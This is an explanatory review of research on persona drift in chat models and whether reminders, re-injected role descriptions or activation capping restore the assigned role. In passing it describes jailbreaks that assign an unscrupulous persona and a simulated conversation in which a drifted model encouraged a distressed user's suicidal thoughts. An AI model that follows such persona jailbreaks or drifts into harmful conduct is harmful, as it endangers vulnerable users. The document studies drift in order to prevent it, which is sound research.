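# Can reminding a language model of its role restore its behaviour after a conversation has knocked it off course?

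## Roles, reminders and what counts as recovery

A language model is a program that continues text, and a chat model is one that its developer has trained to answer in conversation as a particular character, usually a helpful assistant. A company that builds a product on the model can ask for a different character, such as a patient tutor or a companion with a name and a history. The character and its duties make up the model's assigned role. Over a conversation, the model's answers may move away from this role, sometimes slightly and sometimes so far that the role breaks down altogether. The people who run the system can then easily insert a reminder, which is a piece of text that states the role again. A reminder can be anything from a single sentence to a word-for-word repetition of the whole role description, usually called re-injection. Whether reminders work has to be tested by experiment,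 but the answer depends on what counts as working, and the published experiments do not all measure the same thing.

### What the model receives

A chat model carries nothing over from one reply to the next. Anthropic, in *Using the Messages API*, tells developers who build on its Claude models that the service is stateless, so that their software has to send the full history of the conversation with every request. The model computes its reply from that text and from its weights, the numbers that training has fixed, and for the next reply it starts over with a text that is one exchange longer. (A feature still in beta lets Anthropic's servers keep the conversation for a short while. This changes who stores the transcript, and little else.)

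The transcript may be inaccurate or incomplete. Developers can insert assistant turns that the model never wrote, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, allows for this. On some models, developers can also write the opening words of the next reply, a technique called prefill. ChatGPT shortens conversations that have grown too long for the model, and the user may not notice.

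Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, reports a more drastic omission. A personal agent named Paul, running on a Claude model, began to refer to Paul as somebody else. The surrounding software was sending the description of Paul only with the first request of a session. In a two-turn test, the instructions shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478, while the 21 messages of history arrived intact.

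The missing text was part of the system prompt, the block of instructions that comes before the first message. Developers train models to give this block more weight than ordinary messages, and OpenAI publishes the ranking it aims for. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by system messages, instructions from the application's developer, instructions from the user, and stylistic defaults. The model's own earlier answers have no authority in this ranking. In practice, though, a transcript full of bad answers strongly influences the next answer, so the ranking is better read as a training target than as a description of how models behave.

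When instructions have equal rank, the later one takes precedence. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* extends this rule to system messages that a developer adds partway through a conversation, and lists persona changes and one-turn reminders among their uses. A reminder can therefore have the operator's rank or only the user's, and a result for one kind may not hold for the other.

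### Where the default role comes from

The assistant is a product of training. In the first phase, pre-training, the developer trains a network on a huge collection of books, web pages and code to predict how each text continues. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the resulting network to an author with a large cast of characters, because continuing a story or a forum thread well requires some model of how the people in it behave. Prompting alone can make such a network act as a crude assistant. Marks and colleagues mention an early example in which the prompt contained fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant, and the network continued in the same style.

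Fine-tuning goes further because it changes the weights. The developer supplies dialogues and adjusts the network until the assistant's answers come closer to the preferred ones. *Open Character Training* (2025) applies this procedure to eleven personas and three small models. The researchers wrote a constitution for each persona by hand, generated pairs of better and worse answers, and trained the model to favour the better ones. They then trained it on synthetic text in which the model reflects on its own character. Such training gives the model a default role, which it takes up even when the system prompt is empty.

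*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) concludes that fine-tuning steers a model into one region of a space of characters but tethers it there only loosely. The researchers recorded the internal activity of three models while they played about 275 different roles. The roles differed most in how closely they resembled the default assistant, with reviewers and consultants towards the assistant end and ghosts and bards towards the other. The researchers found nearly the same directions of variation in a version of one model from before fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that defaults such as truthfulness should yield only to explicit instructions and "shouldn't quietly drift", but it also grants that no training process covers every situation.

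### How text changes behaviour while the weights stay fixed

A model's weights don't change during a conversation, but the text of the conversation can change the model's behaviour considerably, which researchers call in-context learning. *Learning without training* (2025) proves that, for a class of networks, running a model with a given context produces exactly the same output as running it without that context after a small update to its weights. This update is never actually made, so starting a new conversation is a sure way to undo the effects of the old one, though it also discards the old one's contents. A reminder is meant to undo those effects while the disruptive text stays in place.

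Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer an account that says more about how much text it takes. They treat the model as if it held a degree of belief in each of two hypotheses, for instance that the speaker is a callous person or that the speaker is not, and they let the context act as evidence:

log odds of the callous persona = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio of the context

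The prior odds represent the model's leaning after training, and the likelihood ratio measures how much better the context fits one hypothesis than the other. A sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−log odds)), turns the sum of their logarithms into a probability. In their main experiment, Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, up to 128 examples in which the assistant answered yes or no to statements as somebody with a dark personality trait would. The evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples. The probability of an in-character answer hardly changed at first, rose steeply around one half, then levelled off. The fitted equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with held-out data.

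These experiments did not test reminders, but the equation suggests what effect one might have. Suppose, for illustration, that a reminder shifts the log odds by two units in favour of the original role. If the log odds of the bad persona are 1, the reminder lowers its probability from 73% to 27%, which would look like recovery. If they are 6, the same reminder lowers it from 99.8% to 98.2%, a change too small to notice. The same reminder could therefore work early in a conversation and fail later, even if the model processes it in the same way both times.

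### Four ways to lose the role

Drift is a measurable move away from the assigned role within a conversation. The definition covers only behaviour. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) state in *ContextEcho* that they measure a change in how a model responds and assume nothing about a lasting inner self. Destabilization is drift large enough to break the role, whatever caused it. Researchers have tested reminders on four kinds of destabilization.

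The least dramatic way a conversation can knock a model off course is long ordinary use, with no attack involved. Ding and colleagues took a real programming session of 1,242 turns and asked a model for its favourite programming language at various points in it. The model picked Python when the question followed the real session, but said it had no preference when the question followed meaningless filler of the same length.

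A jailbreak prompt is text written to get answers the model would normally refuse. Often, the writer tells the model to speak as a character with no scruples. The three models that Lu and colleagues tested gave harmful responses to such prompts between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received the question alone. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers under an attack.

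Many-shot pressure works through the number of examples. If a user fills the context with, say, a hundred exchanges in which an assistant agrees with callous statements, the model's next answer tends to follow the pattern. The Llama experiment above applied this kind of pressure, using examples that were each harmless on their own.

In an emotional spiral, emotion builds from turn to turn. Lu and colleagues simulated a long conversation between a distressed user and Llama 3.3 70B. The model moved steadily away from its assistant role and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. A spiral can also develop in the model's own output. Marks and colleagues report that Google's Gemini models sometimes produce expressions of extreme distress when they struggle with a coding task.

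### Preventing, slowing and restoring

If a group of conversations with reminders ends with better scores than a group without, there could be three different explanations. The reminder may have prevented a failure that had not yet begun, slowed a decline that continued anyway, or restored behaviour that had already been lost.

The agent named Paul is a clear case of prevention. When Fraile Navarro sent the persona description with every request, none of 20 sessions showed a failure, compared with 37 of 40 when the description was sent only once. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, by Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), reminders slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Models played students with ADHD over 28 turns, with reminders inserted as user messages labelled "System:". Generic reminders and full re-injections both reduced the rate of decline, by 22% to 38%.

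Showing that a reminder restored behaviour requires observing the failure and then its reversal. Fraile Navarro observed both in five conversations. In all five, the agent treated Paul as a third party while the description was absent and spoke as Paul again once it returned. In ten more sessions, the description came back just before the test question, and all ten answers were sound. These sessions are weaker evidence of restoration because nobody had observed a failure before the description came back. The five conversations also differ from most uses of reminders. They restored a description that had dropped out of the context, whereas most reminders repeat text that is still there but that other material has outweighed.

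Much of the evidence cited in favour of reminders concerns preventing or slowing drift from a role. Such evidence does not show that a reminder can restore the role once the model has drifted. By the time the model needs correcting, the transcript contains its own departures from the role, which, according to Bigelow and colleagues, count as evidence for the wrong character. A one-sentence reminder that is enough at the start may therefore be too weak later.

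### The recovery fraction

To compare repairs across experiments one needs to know how much behaviour was lost and how much of it came back. The recovery fraction puts the two together:

recovery fraction = (score after the reminder − score without it) ÷ (undisturbed score − score without it)

A hypothetical model scores 90 in an undisturbed conversation and 50 after destabilization. Just after a reminder it scores 80, so the fraction of the loss recovered is (80 − 50) ÷ (90 − 50) = 0.75. Ten turns later it scores 60, and the fraction is (60 − 50) ÷ (90 − 50) = 0.25. Someone who measured only the first answer after the reminder would report 75% recovery. The later calculation is correct only if the model would still score 50 at that point without the reminder. If its score would have risen to 55 anyway, the fraction is (60 − 55) ÷ (90 − 55), or about 0.14. Researchers therefore also need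 to continue the destabilized conversation without a reminder, for comparison.

A value of 0 means the reminder restored none of the lost behaviour, and 1 means it restored all of it. A value above 1 means the reminder overshot, for instance by making the model more guarded than it was originally, and a value below 0 means it made the behaviour worse. The formula also works for scores that should be low. If an attack raises the attack success rate from 2% to 80% and a reminder lowers it to 30%, the fraction is (30 − 80) ÷ (2 − 80), or about 0.64.

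However, the formula alone cannot distinguish restoring behaviour from slowing its decline. In the ADHD simulations of Leins and colleagues, the mean score on a symptom scale fell from 27.5 to 7.6 without any intervention, and to 13.2 when the researchers re-injected the persona three times. With 27.5 as the undisturbed score, the formula gives about 0.28 for these means, even though the portrayals with re-injection still lost about half of their initial score. The 0.28 is the share of the decline that was avoided. A claim of restoration also requires the score just before the reminder, which must be lower than the score after it. A high fraction also does not show that the reminder's content caused the effect. Testing that requires a placebo, which is an inserted exchange of the same form on an unrelated subject.

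In most of these experiments, a second language model, called the judge, grades the answers against written criteria. The judge used by Lu and colleagues agreed with a human on whether a response was harmful in 91.6% of 200 samples. Tone is harder to judge. When Ding and colleagues used five families of judges to score drift across 57 coding sessions, the average loss was positive under some judges and negative under others, and the combined estimate from two of them was indistinguishable from zero. A recovery fraction is useless here because it divides by the loss, which may be zero. The judges did agree on which models drifted more than others.

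The choice of which behaviour to measure matters as much as the choice of judge. In some of the sessions where the agent had stopped speaking as Paul, a plain contradiction from the user made the conversation sound normal again. Fraile Navarro then asked 18 of these apparently recovered agents, "who am I talking to right now?" One answered as Paul, and the others answered as Claude. All 17 agents that had received the description throughout answered as Paul. Fraile Navarro had revised the coding scheme behind these figures after the coders disagreed, but the scheme fixed in advance gave similar results, with 0 of 18 and 15 of 17 answering as Paul.

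## How a conversation pulls a model away from its role

A reminder is more likely to work if it acts on whatever caused the drift. Researchers have proposed three main causes: the model gives less and less weight to its instructions, the conversation shifts the model's internal state away from the assistant, or the exchange settles into a pattern that sustains itself. All three may occur in the same conversation. Each has different implications for where a reminder should go, what it should contain and how long its effect will last.

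### Fading attention to the instructions

The models discussed here are transformers. To choose the next token, which is a word or part of a word, a transformer assigns a weight to each earlier token. The softmax function makes these weights positive and scales them to add up to one. The model then combines the information stored at the earlier tokens in proportion to their weights. This operation is called attention, and a large model performs it in many parallel units, called heads, in every layer.

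An attention head's weights add up to a fixed total, so new text can gain weight only if old text loses it. If a head spread its weights evenly, a 100-token system prompt would get half the weight in a 200-token context but only 1% in a 10,000-token one. The prompt therefore contributes less to each new token as the conversation grows.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, proposed that this loss of weight, which they call attention decay, is one reason chatbots stop following their system prompts. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds under different system prompts, such as one to answer in French and another to use a joyful tone. They then went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and collected a new answer.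 A short program scored each new answer. For the French prompt, the score was the probability that the text was French.

Across 200 such conversations, Meta's LLaMA-2-chat-70B followed its system prompt significantly less by the end of the eight rounds. It also began to follow its partner's system prompt, which it had never received and could only have picked up from the partner's messages. GPT-3.5 declined less, losing about 10% of its stability. Both models are several generations old, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about current systems. Leins and colleagues still cite the proposed explanation, attention decay, as a contributing cause of persona drift.

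To look for the mechanism, Li and colleagues added up the attention that a smaller model, LLaMA-2-7B, gave to its system prompt:

π(t) = α(t,1) + α(t,2) + … + α(t,n)

Here α(t,i) is the weight on token i at step t, and the system prompt has n tokens. In the head the researchers plotted, the share π stayed almost level while the model wrote each reply, then dropped sharply between replies. Uniform dilution would have made π decline smoothly, regardless of where turns began and ended.

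The researchers explain the steps geometrically. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers that defines a direction in space. In a simplified transformer, each new vector is a weighted sum of earlier ones, so the model's own words stay within the narrow cone of directions that the system prompt occupies. The other speaker's words can point outside this cone and widen it, which makes the system prompt's directions a smaller part of the whole. The proof leaves out several components of a real transformer, and the researchers describe it as an idealized model.

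These measurements show only that attention and obedience fell together. Li and colleagues therefore tried raising the attention artificially, with a method they named split-softmax. It recalculates the weights after each softmax:

new weight of a system-prompt token = α × π^k / π

new weight of any other token = α × (1 − π^k) / (1 − π)

The exponent k lies between 0 and 1 and sets the strength of the correction. At k = 1 nothing changes, and because π is below one, a smaller k raises it more. If the system prompt receives 4% of the attention and k is 0.5, its share rises to 20%, while the weight of every other token falls by about a sixth. The weights still add up to one, and the tokens within each group keep their relative weights.

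Split-softmax needs no retraining, but the stronger the correction, the worse the model did on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The same was true of two alternatives. One, a form of re-injection, repeated the system prompt before some of the user's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, computes the next token with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference. When the researchers compared the three methods at equal drops in MMLU score, split-softmax gave equal or better stability. In 16-turn conversations, however, it did best in the early turns, and repeating the prompt did best in the later ones. Classifier-free guidance worked very well in the first round and poorly after that.

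So extra attention to the instructions helps the model follow them. This doesn't show that fading attention caused the drift, since extra attention could help no matter what had weakened their effect. In a related experiment, Xiang (2026, *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*) gave small models two different prompts followed by the same human-written passage, and compared the models' internal states along the passage. Because the passage was identical, any difference had to come from the prompt. In trained models, beyond the first layers, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^(−α), where t is the distance from the prompt and α lies between 0.55 and 0.7. With α at 0.6, a tenfold increase in distance leaves about a quarter of the difference.

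Xiang could stop or reverse this fading by adding a bias towards the prompt that cancelled the dilution. Dilution therefore seems to explain why the prompt leaves a weaker trace, at least in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. In multi-turn conversations, a boost that grew with context length tended to improve adherence to instructions, but a constant boost of the same average size helped just as much, so the benefit did not seem specific to offsetting dilution. The growing boost also made the models echo their instructions.

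Attention is an unreliable guide to behaviour in another way. In *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, Santana and Vico (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, a deliberately broken tool and inserted various messages after repeated failures. A supportive message led the model to give up on the tool in 36% of tasks, compared with 8% without a message. The same words in random order drew more attention (an average weight of 0.55, against 0.43 for the supportive message), but the model still gave up in only 8% of tasks. This suggests that a reminder can attract attention without changing behaviour, although the study measured attention in only one layer.

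Attention decay also does not explain what replaces the role. A weaker system prompt might explain why LLaMA-2 stopped answering in French, but its joyful tone had to come from its partner's messages. Other accounts better explain how the transcript supplies new behaviour. One of them, usually applied to many-shot pressure, is that examples act like an implicit update to the weights. Steady dilution does not fit the coding sessions of Ding and colleagues either, because drift was often present at the first measurement and did not grow afterwards.

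### A shift away from the assistant

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and some directions in that space correspond to recognisable traits. Lu and colleagues looked for a direction that separates the default assistant from other characters in Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

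For each of their 275 roles, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers. The questions were ones that different characters would answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. A judge model sorted the answers by how fully the model had taken on the role. The researchers discarded the failures and averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a vector for each role. They did the same for ordinary answers, which the model gave with no system prompt or with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself". A subtraction then gives the direction they call the Assistant Axis:

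Assistant Axis = mean activations as the assistant − mean of the vectors for fully played roles

Projecting the activations of any new answer onto this axis gives a number that is high when the model is behaving like its default self and low when it is behaving like another character.

With this measure, the researchers followed 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation and another model playing the user. In coding and writing, the models moved slightly but stayed in their normal range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, they drifted towards the other end of the axis. This happened in all three models tested and with three different models playing the user. The tested models had no system prompt, so the results concern drift from the trained default. They don't show whether a persona that a company has written into the system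 prompt would drift in the same conversations.

The difference between subjects seems to come from the individual messages. Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages into numerical summaries of their meaning and tested how well these predicted the model's next position on the axis. The latest message alone accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but for only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. Requests for checklists, technical explanations or edits kept the model near the assistant end. It moved away when users disclosed emotional vulnerability, pressed it to reflect on its own nature or demanded that it describe its inner experience.

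A coding conversation consists mostly of bounded requests, and each one prompts the model to act as the assistant again. A user who is distressed, or who wants the model to admit that it is conscious, keeps prompting it to act as something else. Writing conversations mostly keep the model in its role because so much of the work is editing, but a request for a rougher, more ironic voice also moved the models away from it. On this reading, each message largely determines the model's position afresh, rather than adding to a steady drift out of its role. But the simulated users wrote each message in reply to the model's last answer, so an answer that had already drifted could have prompted another message of the same kind. The regression cannot separate these influences.

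Moving away from the assistant end of the axis also makes harmful answers more likely, though not inevitable. In Qwen3 32B, the researchers used 2,750 openings to place the model at different points on the axis, then followed each with 440 harmful questions. Answers from the assistant end were very rarely harmful, and position correlated moderately with harm. The angel and demon roles lie about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon. The axis therefore measures how far the model has moved from its default, but gives little information about which character it has moved towards.

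Other directions would also serve the same purpose. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds one from a similar contrast between assistant answers and role-play, and uses it only as a scale, without claiming it is unique. Amplifying or suppressing internal features linked to narrative text moved the model along this scale, even when those features were almost inactive in ordinary assistant answers. Playing a character and telling a story may therefore rely on some of the same mechanisms.

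### Pushing the model back without words

If drift is a displacement, it should be possible to reverse it by acting on the activations directly. Lu and colleagues did this with activation capping, which prevents the model's position on the axis from falling below a minimum:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

In this formula, h stands for the activations at one layer, v for the Assistant Axis (scaled to length one), h·v for the current position along the axis, and τ for the minimum position. If τ is 10 and the position is 12, the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If the position is 7, the smaller of −3 and 0 is −3, so the formula adds 3v to the activations, which raises the position to 10. The formula changes the activations only along the axis.

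The researchers set the minimum near the average position of ordinary assistant answers and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On 1,100 jailbreak prompts that assign the model an unscrupulous persona, the rate of harmful answers fell by nearly 60%. The attacks had succeeded at least 65% of the time without capping, so more than a quarter still worked after the reduction. Overall performance did not fall on four tests covering instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and the minimum by comparing many settings on these same jailbreak and capability tests, which probably makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new ones.

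They then replayed several long conversations with the same user messages and the cap switched on. Llama, which had encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts, now recognised signs of serious distress and suggested contacting other people. The replays are persuasive evidence that capping can keep a model from leaving its role, but they don't show that it can restore the role, because the cap was active from the first token and the transcript never filled up with bad answers. When Ding and colleagues pushed a model back along the same axis after a long coding session, its activations recovered but its behaviour did not.

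Most people who would write a reminder also can't use capping, because it requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model through an interface doesn't have. Capping is mainly useful here as a test of the theory. In these models, at least, changing the position on the axis changes behaviour without adding text or repeating the role.

### Settling into recurring patterns

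An attractor in a dynamical system is a state, or a set of states, that the system tends to reach from many starting points. A marble in a bowl, for example, rolls back to the bottom after a nudge. Long conversations may have something similar. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, recount the best-known example, which Anthropic reported in 2025. When two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, more than 90% of their conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. One suggested cause is that each copy replied with a slightly stronger version of what it had received.

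Ko and Geiping looked for such tendencies in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. Models debated either copies of themselves or different models. The researchers converted each reply into 384 numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted the average for the topic to make the reply's style stand out. In debates between copies, replies from different models started close together by this measure, then drifted apart as each model moved toward its own area. Repeated runs ended in similar areas, and the same separation appeared when both copies had a neutral role instead of a side to defend.

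The main statistic used to show that these areas are separate is weaker evidence than it appears. It divides the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own final replies. The paper treats values above one as a sign that the models are separate, but the distance already includes that spread, so the ratio can never fall below one. Two models with the same distribution of replies would score two, and four of the eight models in the study score less than that. The repeated runs and the paths of the debates are better evidence that each model has its own typical ending.

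In debates between different models, Claude Haiku 4.5 moved on average about 27% of the way from its usual endpoint towards its partner's, while GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way. Claude Haiku's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. Some models lost the role their system prompt had assigned. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended towards neutral positions whichever side they were on, and GPT models told to oppose a proposal became more supportive of it. Grok 4.1 kept its strong stance throughout.

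*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a mechanism that could produce such patterns, although none of the evidence above identifies the cause. The paper studied models that carry out tasks over many turns, such as finding a way through a maze. The models used their own earlier replies as examples to imitate. As the history grew, they gave more attention to those replies, while attention to the user's messages stayed about the same. They also focused on words in similar positions, so the tenth word of a new reply, for example, drew heavily on words around the tenth position of previous replies.

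Cutting the history reduced this effect. Whenever the history reached twelve rounds, the researchers deleted all but the latest one. This raised Qwen3-8B's average score across eight tasks from 54.4 to 68.9. Adding a summary of the deleted material gave 68.8, so the gain seems to have come from removing the old replies. These scores measure task completion, and long histories can hurt performance for other reasons, but the same kind of imitation might contribute to role drift and to the self-reinforcing distress that some models show after repeated failures.

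### What this means for reminders

If a model drifts from its role because its attention to the role decays, repeating the role near the end of the context should work better than repeating it earlier, since less later text competes with it. Experiments by Li and colleagues are consistent with this prediction, as repeated system prompts had an advantage in late turns. Ding and colleagues also found that a reminder in a recent user turn worked better than the same identity text in the system prompt, although the recent version included an example of the desired format. Neither experiment measured whether the reminder restored the lost attention, so it remains uncertain whether attention decay explains these results.

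If the problem is a shift in activations, any message that calls for ordinary assistance should help, even if it doesn't mention the role. In an example from Lu and colleagues, a jailbreak had made Qwen3 32B act as a broker of inside information. The user then asked several practical questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and the model's position on the axis returned to the normal range. When the user next asked how to get a fake passport, the model refused in half of the repeated runs, though it had consistently answered the earlier unethical requests. Its behaviour was partly restored without a reminder, but this example is a single conversation.

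The activation account also implies that returning a model to its default assistant behaviour restores its assigned role only if that role is the default assistant. A companion character with a name and a history may lie some way down the axis from the default assistant, so a message that brings back the assistant would replace one departure from the role with another. Lu and colleagues did not test this, since their drifting models had no system prompt to return to.

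If the drifted behaviour is an attractor, a model should return to it as the reminder recedes into the conversation. Ko and Geiping did not test reminders, so the nearest evidence comes from *Drift No More*, by Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025). They had models play customers with fixed goals in simulated shop and airline conversations, and restated the goal at turns 4 and 7. They measured drift as the divergence between a model's next-word predictions and those of GPT-4.1, which served as a reference for behaviour that fits the goal. For most models, the divergence dropped immediately after a reminder, but in some cases it rose again in later turns. Averaged over whole conversations, reminders reduced it by 6% to 12%.

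Dongre and colleagues interpret drift as a process that settles at an equilibrium. They fitted a straight line to the changes from turn to turn:

change in divergence = a + b × current divergence

If b is negative, the divergence tends to fall when it is above an equilibrium of −a/b and rise when it is below. With b at −0.5, if a reminder lowered the divergence by 8 units, 4 units of that reduction would remain after one turn, 2 after two turns and 1 after three. To have a lasting effect, reminders would need to be repeated or to lower the equilibrium itself. The estimated equilibrium fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B version.

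The fit is weak evidence for a pull towards equilibrium. Values that fluctuate randomly around a constant level, with no turn influencing the next, also produce a slope of −1, and the slopes for the 70B model were −1.05 without reminders and −1.01 with them. The conversations were also short, so each estimate rests on few turns. The study does support the simpler conclusions that drift did not grow without limit in these conversations and that some of the improvement after a reminder was temporary.

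A model could relapse after a reminder even if no attractor exists, because the reminder also loses attention as it becomes old text, and the next emotional message can move the activations again. An experimenter could test for these causes by repeating the reminder at every turn and keeping the user's messages neutral. If the model still returned to its earlier pattern, neither fading attention nor the latest message would explain it, and its own past replies would be the likelier cause. Deleting those replies should then work better than adding another reminder.

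## Repeating or restoring the persona description

The most direct way to counter drift is to show the model its persona description again. Whoever runs the system must choose how much of the description to repeat, when to repeat it, and whether to put it in the system prompt or among the messages. Leins and colleagues examined the first two choices in 1,200 simulated conversations. Their reminders slowed drift but did not stop it.

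### Students who lose their symptoms

Developers of tutoring software sometimes test it on simulated students. Such a test is of little use if a student who should have trouble concentrating stops having it halfway through. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), an earlier study by the same group, assessed simulated students with ADHD using a symptom questionnaire that the model completed in character and other models' ratings of its behaviour in the conversation. According to Leins and colleagues, models can keep describing themselves as the persona requires when asked directly, while their spontaneous behaviour reflects the persona less and less. Forgetting the description therefore can't fully explain the change in behaviour.

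In the newer experiment, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student who tells a friend about the school day. The persona description listed symptoms such as careless mistakes, unfinished projects and interrupting people. Its two versions differed only in whether the student had these symptoms often (high intensity) or sometimes (moderate). DeepSeek also played the friend, who asked short, open questions. Each side spoke 14 times.

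Seven times per conversation, after every four turns, all four models rated the student's behaviour in those turns on 18 items from the Conners' Adult ADHD Rating Scales, an established questionnaire. Each item scores from 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 54, and the researchers averaged the four models' ratings. The models saw neither the persona description nor the earlier turns when rating. They agreed closely with one another, but this doesn't show that a clinician would give the same scores. The study also had no human conversations for comparison, and a real student might also mention fewer symptoms after the first complaints about the day.

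### Six conditions

One group of conversations had no reminders. Two groups received a full re-injection, which began "As a reminder of your persona:" and then repeated the whole description. Two more received a two-sentence reminder, which began "Remember your persona specified in the system prompt" and then told the model to continue in a way that "naturally reflects these characteristics". For each text, one group received it on a fixed schedule, after checkpoints 2, 4 and 6. The other received it adaptively, at any checkpoint from 2 to 6 where the score had moved about 4.3 points or more from its value at the first checkpoint.

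The last group also had adaptive timing, but a separate monitor model wrote each reminder to suit the conversation. The monitor received the persona description, the last four messages and a table comparing the latest rating on each of the 18 items with the rating at the first checkpoint. It then wrote two to four sentences of advice. For example, if the student had become too calm, the monitor might suggest a way to show restlessness in the current situation.

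The results of Leins and colleagues, averaged over models and intensities, were as follows:

| Reminder | Timing | Typical number | First score | Last score | Change per checkpoint after the second | Cut in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 27.5 | 7.6 | −2.39 | – |
| Short reminder | Fixed | 3 | 26.9 | 10.9 | −1.86 | 22% |
| Short reminder | Adaptive | 5 | 26.6 | 10.6 | −1.74 | 27% |
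| Full re-injection | Fixed | 3 | 26.3 | 13.2 | −1.56 | 35% |
| Full re-injection | Adaptive | 4 | 26.2 | 12.9 | −1.47 | 38% |
| Specific instruction | Adaptive | 3 | 26.6 | 18.9 | −0.32 | 87% |

The percentages cover only the decline after the second checkpoint. Without reminders, the score fell by about 20 points in all. About 12 of those points were lost over the last five intervals, at 2.39 points per checkpoint, and the other 8 or so in the first interval, before any reminder could take effect. The specific instructions avoided about 57% of the whole loss, compared with 28% for re-injection on the fixed schedule and 17% for the short reminder on the same schedule.

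Re-injection did better than the short reminder by 0.28 points per checkpoint. The difference was statistically significant across all conversations, but not for either persona intensity alone. For the moderate persona, the short reminder did not do significantly better than no reminder. Leins and colleagues suggest that, with a short reminder, the model still has to locate the description and infer what it implies for the next reply, so the reminder may be enough for a striking persona but not for a subtle one.

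The 87% figure needs more caution than the others because the monitor worked from ratings on the same 18 items that later determined the score. Its advice could therefore raise the score without making the portrayal as a whole more faithful. For example, a student who follows advice to fidget will score higher on fidgeting. The advice also tried to return the student to its behaviour at the first checkpoint, so it would have preserved an inaccurate opening as well as an accurate one. And the condition combined a second model, recent context and item-by-item feedback, any of which could have produced the gain. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that models can describe a persona they no longer act out, and such models may need help applying the description more than they need to see it again.

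No group received a placebo, such as an inserted message about the weather. The three kinds of text had different effects, which suggests that content matters, but any interruption might have produced part of the benefit they shared.

### Why adaptive timing did not help

In the study, adaptive timing, which gives reminders when the model needs them, was not clearly better than a fixed schedule. It slowed the decline by 0.11 points per checkpoint more, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.29.

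Part of the reason is that an adaptive reminder is sent only after the score has moved by the threshold amount, whereas a scheduled one can come earlier. The threshold was also too low to be selective. By the second checkpoint, the average conversation had lost roughly 8 points, almost twice the 4.3 needed. Reminders rarely brought the score back near its starting level, so most conversations stayed beyond the threshold and received another reminder at the next opportunity. The short reminder typically came at all five possible checkpoints, so in practice the adaptive system produced a denser schedule, with the added work of scoring the conversations.

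Adaptive timing led to higher scores at checkpoints 4 and 6, when the conversations on the fixed schedule had gone four turns without a new reminder. A different trigger, for instance one that responds to a sudden drop in score since the previous checkpoint, might be more selective, but the study tested only one trigger.

### What happened between reminders

On the fixed schedule, the mean score hardly changed across intervals with a reminder, falling by 0.55 points with the short reminder and rising by 0.82 with re-injection. Across intervals without one, it fell by 4.77 and 5.19 points, respectively.

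Those two larger figures overstate the relapse, because they include the steep drop at the start of the conversation, before the first reminder. If that drop was about 8 points, as in the control group, the average drop in the other two intervals was still between 3 and 4 points. The control group lost 2.4 points per interval in this phase, so some of what a reminder gained seems to have disappeared by the next checkpoint. In a stricter test that corrected for multiple comparisons, conversations with scheduled reminders differed significantly from the control group only at checkpoints 3, 5 and 7, right after each reminder.

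A follow-up with five scheduled reminders instead of three supports the same conclusion. At checkpoint 6, only the five-reminder group had just received a reminder. Its mean score was higher than the three-reminder group's by 4.6 points with re-injection and 3.4 points with the short reminder. At checkpoint 7, when both groups had just received one, the gaps shrank to 0.3 and 1.3 points, so the two additional reminders had almost no lasting effect. The comparison is rough because Leins and colleagues generated the two sets of conversations in separate runs.

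A temporary lift can also look like a slower decline in the fitted rates. If each re-injection raised the score at the next checkpoint by 4.6 points and had no other effect, a straight line through all six checkpoints would be flatter by about 0.4 points per checkpoint, because the raised checkpoints (3, 5 and 7) come later on average than the others (2, 4 and 6). The measured difference from the control group was 0.83, so brief improvements could account for nearly half of the apparent slowing.

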